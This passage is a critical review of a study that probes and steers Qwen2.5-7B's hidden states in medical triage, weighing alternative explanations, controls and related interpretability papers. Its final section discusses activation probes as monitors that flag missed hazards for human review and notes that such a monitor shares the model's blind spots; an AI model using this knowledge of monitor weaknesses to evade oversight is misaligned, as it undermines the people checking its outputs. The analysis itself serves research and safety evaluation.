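A mechanism much simpler than self-knowledge would also produce a separating direction. Suppose Qwen's hidden states contain a graded signal for urgency, and Qwen recommends urgent action whenever the signal passes a threshold. If six hazards have signals of 1 to 6 and the threshold is 3.5, Qwen recommends urgent action for the hazards at 4, 5 and 6 and misses those at 1, 2 and 3. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states then points along the urgency signal and separates the groups perfectly. Smoke density likewise separates fires that set off a smoke alarm from fires that don't, even though the alarm has no knowledge of what it has detected.

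The signal doesn't have to be very closely related to the decision to produce the published separation. Let y be the quantity that Qwen compares with its threshold, including any randomness from sampling, and let ρ be the correlation between y and the urgency signal. If both are normally distributed and 45.1% of the hazards pass the threshold, the reported and missed hazards differ by 1.60 standard deviations on y, and by 1.60ρ on the signal. Allowing for the reduced spread within each group gives

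d = 1.60ρ / √(1 − 0.63ρ²)

A correlation of 0.55 between the signal and the decision would give the reported Cohen's d of 0.97, and the signal would then account for only about 30% of the variation in the decision. The reported AUROC of 0.814 corresponds to a d of 1.26, which would require a correlation of 0.67. The true correlation could be lower, because testing the vector on the same cases used to build it has probably inflated both the reported d and the AUROC.

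However, this graded signal can't be the hazard probe's score. The probe's AUROC within the vignettes is at least 0.92. If its scores are roughly normal, a threshold with Qwen's false alarm rate of 32.4% would detect at least 94% of the hazards there, but Qwen reported only 47.0%. Basu and colleagues are therefore right that Qwen's answers leave a lot of hazard information unused, whatever its origin. The threshold account only requires that a weaker signal, such as how urgent a message sounds, determines the wording of the answer.

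The claim that Qwen "knows that it knows" has another problem, which doesn't depend on the threshold account. Basu and colleagues interpret a high score along the TSV as meaning that Qwen will act on its knowledge, and the hazards Qwen misses are the ones with low scores. So when Qwen fails to act, its internal state tends to lack the signal that is supposed to show that it knows, and therefore doesn't conflict with its failure to act.

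To provide evidence of self-knowledge, a study would have to show that Qwen represents its own reliability, beyond the danger signs in the message. One step would be to remove the hazard direction from each state and check whether the rest of the TSV still separates reported from missed hazards in new cases. If it didn't, a threshold on a hazard signal would be enough to explain the original separation. If it did, the remaining separation could still reflect alarm, subject or wording rather than self-knowledge.

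### Recall instead of truth

Studies of factual questions have also found that a direction can separate right from wrong answers without representing truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong but is using a strong association from its training data, whereas a model that names a city for someone it has no stored information about is guessing.

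The triage study separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the words that name the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. It classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

| Model | Signal given to the probe | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
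| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | State at the subject | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | State at the last token | 0.63 | 0.92 |

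The probes easily distinguished correct answers from guesses but did much worse when the error came from a strong association. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an associated error, which selects errors that rely on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but note that associated errors also resemble correct answers when the researchers disturb the states at the subject or last token. The AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is still clearly above chance, so some information about truth may remain.

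In triage, a phrase like "throat swelling" would have a strong association with advice to call an ambulance, because the two probably often appeared together in Qwen's training data. A dangerous combination of two ordinary medicines has no phrase with that kind of association. A TSV that marked the strength of these associations would separate reported hazards from missed ones, but it would also give high scores to benign messages that mention a frightening symptom.

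### Commitment to an answer

Other researchers have found signals that track whether a model will stand by its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the triage study. He trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions where the model repeated a wrong answer when asked to answer again, which shouldn't happen if the probe measures truth. The score also rose when Qwen switched to the correct answer and fell when it gave up a correct one, so it didn't simply increase as the conversation went on.

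Tran concludes that on this model the probe's score is associated with the persistence of an answer. The association held on questions that the probe had not seen in training. He found some support for it in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on unseen questions for the other four models. It may therefore be specific to a few models, including the one relevant here.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) separates commitment from correctness more directly. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or to abstain. Right and wrong answers can each end in commitment or abstention, so there are four groups to analyze. The triage study has the same kind of design but uses only two of its groups for the TSV.

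If stated confidence were a noisy measure of the evidence for an answer, and the model abstained below some threshold, confidence would predict abstention better than correctness even without a separate commitment signal. Kumaran therefore ran a test similar to the one proposed above for the TSV, removing the part of stated confidence that the probability of the chosen answer could explain. In eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This supports a separate commitment signal if the answer's probability captures most of the evidence for the answer.

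Probes on the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result.

| Position of the hidden state | AUROC for later commitment or abstention | AUROC for correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the question, before the answer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The directions of the commitment and correctness probes had a cosine of −0.01 at the layer where the commitment probe did best. A hidden state can therefore predict very accurately what a model will do with an answer while carrying little information about whether the answer is right. The triage study's hidden states come from the prompt alone, so the closer comparison is the first row, where both signals are much weaker. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict correctness from the end of the question on trivia and several other sets of simple facts, so the near-chance figure for correctness is not universal.

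The commitment scores in Gemma also formed two peaks, 3.06 standard deviations apart, and the smaller peak contained about the same share of cases as the share on which the model abstained. The TSV's scores show no sign of such a split. Two normal groups of similar size form two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and the reported distance is 0.97. The TSV's scores therefore fit a graded signal better than a decision Qwen has made before it starts to answer.

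### Reasoning and decisions in newer models

Researchers have looked for a gap between knowledge and action in much newer models by comparing parts of their written output. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't match it.

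This gap is far smaller than the one in the triage study. The largest gap, 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, accounts for roughly 13% of the items that model failed to answer correctly, while the triage argument implies that Qwen 2.5's hidden states represented nearly all of the hazards it missed. But the two figures measure different things. Written reasoning can leave out information that the hidden states contain, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

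Even the smaller gap may overstate how often a model knows the right answer. An automatic scorer checked whether the reasoning contained the correct step. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap often arose when a model listed several acceptable treatments and then asked for more information, or named the deciding biomarker and then offered several treatments side by side. A model that lists three options, one of them correct, hasn't shown that it knows which to choose. The most cautious models had the largest gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest because it committed more readily, but it often committed to the wrong action and scored lowest on the guideline questions, so a small gap doesn't indicate good decisions.

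Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, report a wider gap in hospital cases that develop over time. At each of 240 points across 40 cases, a model had to identify the relevant evidence in the record and propose the next actions. The median F1 score across 12 models was 48.4% for recognising evidence and 11.8% for choosing actions. F1 combines the share of a model's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found.

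As with the probe and Qwen's answers, the two scores come from tasks of unequal difficulty. Picking relevant items from a record is easier than writing a list of actions that matches the one the physicians approved. Ding and colleagues had three physicians complete 50 of the same checkpoints, and they averaged 19 points higher than the models on actions. If the models did about as well on those checkpoints as on the full set, the physicians scored only about 31%. A good part of the drop from evidence to action therefore probably comes from the task and its scoring. But the physicians' lead was larger for actions than for using evidence or judging the patient's state, so the models do seem to have particular trouble choosing actions.

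## Adding the vector to the model's activations

A direction can separate reported hazards from missed ones without influencing what Qwen writes. Steering is a stronger test because the researcher changes the hidden state and checks whether the answer changes too. Basu and colleagues did this for all 144 hazards, and at a high enough steering strength Qwen reported about a quarter of the hazards it had missed. Gaps in the design make it hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the vector, or whether Qwen just became more likely to report hazards, real or not.

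### The steering results

While Qwen was generating its answer, Basu and colleagues added alpha × TSV to the last token's hidden state at layer 23, which leaves only four or five later layers to process the change. The TSV has length 1, so alpha is the length of the added vector. They tried alpha values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

A correction is a hazard that Qwen missed without steering but reported with it, and a disruption is the reverse. The net gain is the number of corrections minus the number of disruptions.

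| Vector | Layer | Alpha | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections disrupted (of 65) | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSV | 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random direction | 23 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| TSV | 23 | 5 | not reported | not reported | +10 |
| Random direction | 23 | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| TSV | 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| Random direction | 23 | 10 | not run | not run | – |
| Same formula | 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
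| Same formula | 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |

At a strength of 1, the TSV did no better than a random direction. At 10, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 55.6%, with 19 answers changing in the direction that raises it and 4 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the steered answers very probably contain the listed urgent phrases more often.

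Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 experiment activation patching, but it is steering, because they added a vector instead of replacing a hidden state.

Their other two methods did worse. Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and steering the hazard-related ones worked best when they switched those concepts off. That corrected 17 of 85 misses and disrupted 25 of 47 detections, while switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and disrupted 29 detections. For Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a large set of features, and raised the features associated with hazards. Neither this nor raising random features corrected any misses or disrupted any detections. They suggest that later layers compensated, but the result would be the same if the change had never taken effect in the running model.

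### Sampled answers before, greedy answers after

Qwen's original answers were random samples, whereas the steered answers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This difference alone could change whether a borderline hazard is reported.

Basu and colleagues say they chose greedy decoding so that comparisons of steered and unsteered answers would be reproducible. That suggests they also ran Qwen greedily without steering, but they report no such run. In their steering results, they still refer to the 79 misses and 65 detections from the sampled run. A greedy run would be unlikely to produce the same counts, so they probably compared greedy steered answers with sampled unsteered ones.

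The results at a strength of 1 also point to this. Three vectors gave equal numbers of corrections and disruptions, with 5 of each for one vector, 6 for another and 7 for the third. The change of decoding alone could produce this pattern if greedy answers report hazards about as often as sampled ones.

If so, about six changes each way are noise, and at a strength of 10 steering accounts for about 13 of the 19 corrections. The noise cancels out, so it wouldn't change the net gain of 15. But if greedy decoding alone makes Qwen report more hazards, part of the net gain isn't due to steering either. Having Qwen answer the 144 hazards greedily without the vector would settle this with very little computation.

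### The random control

At a strength of 5, adding the TSV gives a net gain 16 cases higher than adding a random direction. This is the best evidence that the vector's direction matters, and not only the size of the change to the activations. The main result uses a strength of 10, but there is no random control at that strength because running it would have exceeded the four-hour limit on computing time.

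The control also appears to be a single random direction. For a small push, reversing the direction roughly reverses the effect, so a direction with a net gain of −6 might have a gain of +6 when reversed. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in stories written by an OLMo model, found a random direction that lowered its measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher strength. Testing many random directions would show how widely such effects vary.

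A vector computed with the same formula from shuffled labels would be an even better control than a random direction of the same length. Like the TSV, it would tend to follow the axes along which hidden states vary most, so it might affect answers more than a random direction would.

Basu and colleagues computed the TSV from the same 144 hazards they used to test steering. This overlap is probably less serious for steering than for the AUROC, because there is no obvious reason why a direction fitted to a message's peculiarities would make Qwen recommend urgent action. Still, they don't show that the vector works on new hazards.

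### Strength, token and layer

Basu and colleagues call a strength of 10 high but don't report the length of the hidden states at layer 23. Park and colleagues measured lengths of 300 to 330 at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. If layer 23 is similar, a strength of 10 changes the state by about 3% of its length, and a strength of 1 by about 0.3%. Hidden states at layer 23 may be shorter, which would make both percentages larger.

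In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) set the size of each push as a fraction of the hidden state's length. They compare pushes that have the same side effect, measured by how much a push changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text. In their standard comparison, the allowed side effect is that of a 10% push along the difference of means in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but only that of a 1% push in Gemma 3 12B, so the same percentage is not equally strong in every model.

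In the triage results, the net gain rose from 0 to 10 to 15 as the strength increased, and a strength of 10 caused no more disruptions than a strength of 1. The tests stopped at 10, which could be why 76% of misses remained uncorrected. A higher strength might correct more of them before the answers deteriorate.

The vector may also be a poor match for the token it is added to. Basu and colleagues computed it from averages over all input tokens but added it only to the last token. Suppose that reported and missed hazards differ by (3, 4) in their averages and by (4, −3) in their last tokens. The TSV is then (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the last-token difference, so adding it to a missed hazard's last token does not move that token along the direction that separates missed hazards from reported ones.

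The mismatch may have done little harm. The layer 22 experiment was in the part of the study that used last-token states, so its vector probably came from those states. At a strength of 5, that vector had a net gain of 11, compared with 10 for the TSV.

The choice of layer may matter more. Wu and colleagues tested steering with a difference of means at two layers of each of two Gemma models, and scored the results from 0 to 2. The score fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20 in the 2B model, and from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31 in the 9B model. Layer 23 of Qwen's 28 layers is proportionally deeper than either of the lower-scoring layers. The hazard probe's scores determined the choice of layer, but they do not show where steering works best.

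### More alarms or better triage

Basu and colleagues report corrections and disruptions only for real hazards, where raising an alarm is always right. A vector that made Qwen more likely to raise an alarm on any message would correct many misses and disrupt few detections, as theirs did at a strength of 10. They give no results for steering Qwen on the 256 benign messages, so the number of extra false alarms is unknown.

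Steering raises sensitivity by 10.4 percentage points. If it also added more than 26 false alarms, about 12% of the 216 benign messages that Qwen had correctly cleared, specificity would fall by more than sensitivity rose, and the average of the two would fall. If steering changed Qwen's answers on those benign messages as often as it did on missed hazards, it would add about 52 false alarms and lower specificity from 84.4% to about 64%. Steering may well change answers on benign messages less often, and a clinic might accept many false alarms to catch one more emergency, but the trade-off can't be judged without knowing how many false alarms steering adds.

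The keyword rule may also inflate the number of corrections. Roughly 40 of the 79 misses contained third-person advice, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and steering could "correct" one of these by changing the wording to "call your doctor". Applying the same rule to steered and unsteered answers prevents this bias only if steering doesn't affect the wording, and a vector computed from keyword labels could easily do so. If the 19 corrections were spread evenly over the 79 cases, only nine or ten would be hazards that Qwen had really missed. Applying the refined parser to the steered answers would give the actual number.

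They also do not report whether the steered advice was still medically sound in other respects. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that a poor combination of method, model and target behaviour could severely affect other behaviours.

A more cautious prompt would have been a useful comparison. Basu and colleagues wrote one telling the model to look carefully for signs of urgency, such as allergic reactions and suicidal thoughts, but they used it only with Steerling-8B. If the same prompt corrected as many of Qwen's misses as the TSV, steering would have little practical value here.

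### Why good detectors can steer badly

Wu and colleagues compared detection and steering for 500 concepts. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so any zero makes it zero. They chose the best steering strength for each concept on one set of instructions and tested it on another.

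| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature for its AUROC greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering. The steering tasks involve making a model mention a topic, which is different from changing a medical judgement, but the results show that a high AUROC does not guarantee that a vector will steer the model well.

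Because prompting performed so well, it also matters more that the triage study did not compare its method with prompting. The ReFT-r1 result supports Basu and colleagues' suggestion that training might succeed where adding a precomputed vector fails.

Sadeghi and Becker examined the directions between the two methods. They started from Fisher's discriminant and added a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to the covariance matrix Σ:

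w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀), scaled to length 1

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the two groups. A small λ gives a direction close to Fisher's discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. In the earlier six-case example, the direction is (0, 1) when λ = 0 and (0.54, 0.84) when λ = 4.25, the average variance per dimension. It approaches (0.60, 0.80) as λ grows.

They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did when their side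 effects were equal, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

These results support the triage study's use of a difference of means, but they also expose a weakness in its main argument, which contrasts near-perfect detection with poor correction. The AUROC of 0.982 belongs to the hazard probe, whereas the study steered with the TSV, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the hazard direction. Basu and colleagues never added the hazard direction itself to Qwen's hidden states, so their results can't show that the direction that detects hazards so well fails to correct errors.

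Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied differences of means in the attention heads of three models, including Qwen 2.5 14B. Some of these vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well, but the model consistently expressed the concept less when they were added. To find such vectors without generating any text, they measured how steering one head affected the scores in later heads that also detected the concept. They reversed the vector's sign if those scores fell. This improved inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The TSV's net gains at strengths of 5 and 10 suggest that it isn't inverted. Subtracting it would be a useful check, because Qwen should then miss more hazards if the vector affects the decision in the expected direction.

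According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with a difference of means works when a concept lines up with the model's output matrix at the chosen layer, and fails when the layer represents the concept only in a nonlinear form. In the triage study, the hazard words had low ranks, and Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's hazard detection is distributed over many dimensions. But the ranks are weak evidence that this explains why steering left most misses uncorrected, because Basu and colleagues measured them just before the first word of the answer, and few answers begin with "ambulance". Even at the last layer, only 1 of the 65 reported hazards had any of the six words in the top 100.

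Each of Braun's training examples paired a matching and a non-matching answer to the same question, so he could compute a difference for every pair. He also found that the average of these differences steered more reliably when they pointed in similar directions. The triage data can't provide such pairs, because each message has only one prompt state and belongs to only one group. The TSV could be an average over several unrelated reasons for missing a hazard, which would fit Basu and colleagues' own suggestion that no single vector captures the decision.

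Steering may work best on errors that were nearly right. Sadeghi and Becker sampled several answers to each of 4,000 trivia questions and then steered the models towards abstaining. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models on questions where the wrong answer varied between samples, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points where the same wrong answer recurred.

Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when the model had answered the same question correctly in another sample. In those cases, it corrected 3% to 11% of the errors, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction, although each group had only 33 to 71 questions. The vector mostly changed whether the model gave a definite answer.

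Like abstaining, recommending urgent action is a cautious response that Qwen could give to almost any message. The 19 corrected hazards may be the ones Qwen was already close to reporting. Sampling ten answers to each message without steering would test this. If Qwen raised an alarm in three or four of the ten samples for the corrected hazards and in none for the uncorrected ones, the vector would mainly be changing Qwen's answers in borderline cases.

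### The probe as a monitor

Basu and colleagues propose using a hazard probe to flag cases for human review instead of making Qwen correct itself. The probe would classify each message from its hidden states, and a person would check any message that the probe classed as hazardous but Qwen did not.

On the study's data, using the probe to flag messages for review would work much better than steering. Qwen did not flag 295 messages, 79 of which were hazards. The probe made 15 errors over all 400 messages in cross-validation. Even if all 15 were among the hazards Qwen missed, the probe would flag 64 of the 79, compared with the 19 that steering corrected. Reviewers would have to read between 64 and 94 messages, at most 15 of them benign.

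The workload would be quite different in a clinic, where hazards are rare. About 60 of 1,000 messages like the study's real ones would be hazards. Qwen would miss about 45 of them and clear about 850 benign messages. If the probe detected 90% of hazards, it would flag about 40 of the misses. If it also flagged 5% of the benign messages, it would add about 42 false flags, and roughly half of the reviews would find a hazard. If it flagged 20% of the benign messages, there would be 170 false flags, and only one in five reviews would find a hazard.

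Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's results on real messages separately. The 188 benign messages could give a fair estimate of the false-flag rate, but the 12 hazards are too few to show how many the probe would catch. The overall AUROC is a poor guide because it partly reflects writing style.

Sadeghi and Becker combined steering with monitoring by steering the model only on questions that a probe had flagged. In Qwen3.5-9B, this kept 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of correct answers from 3 percentage points to 0.8. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7 points to 2 but kept only 65% of the extra abstentions. In triage, the same approach could limit false alarms by not steering the model on messages that look benign. But a developer who trusts the probe enough to base steering on it could send the flagged messages to a nurse instead.

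The TSV would be a poor monitor by itself. Basu and colleagues built it only from hazards, so a low score could mean either a missed hazard or a benign message that Qwen correctly cleared. At most, it could help rank messages that the hazard probe has already flagged.

The monitor that Basu and colleagues propose would read the same hidden states that Qwen uses to write its answer, although they describe it as independent. If those states did not represent a danger, the probe and Qwen could both miss it. A separate classifier that reads only the message would avoid this shared weakness and might be almost as accurate. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.940 for the linear probe. The triage probe's strong results at layer 0 suggest that the gap could be small for triage too. If so, a clinic could have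 its monitor without access to the model's activations.
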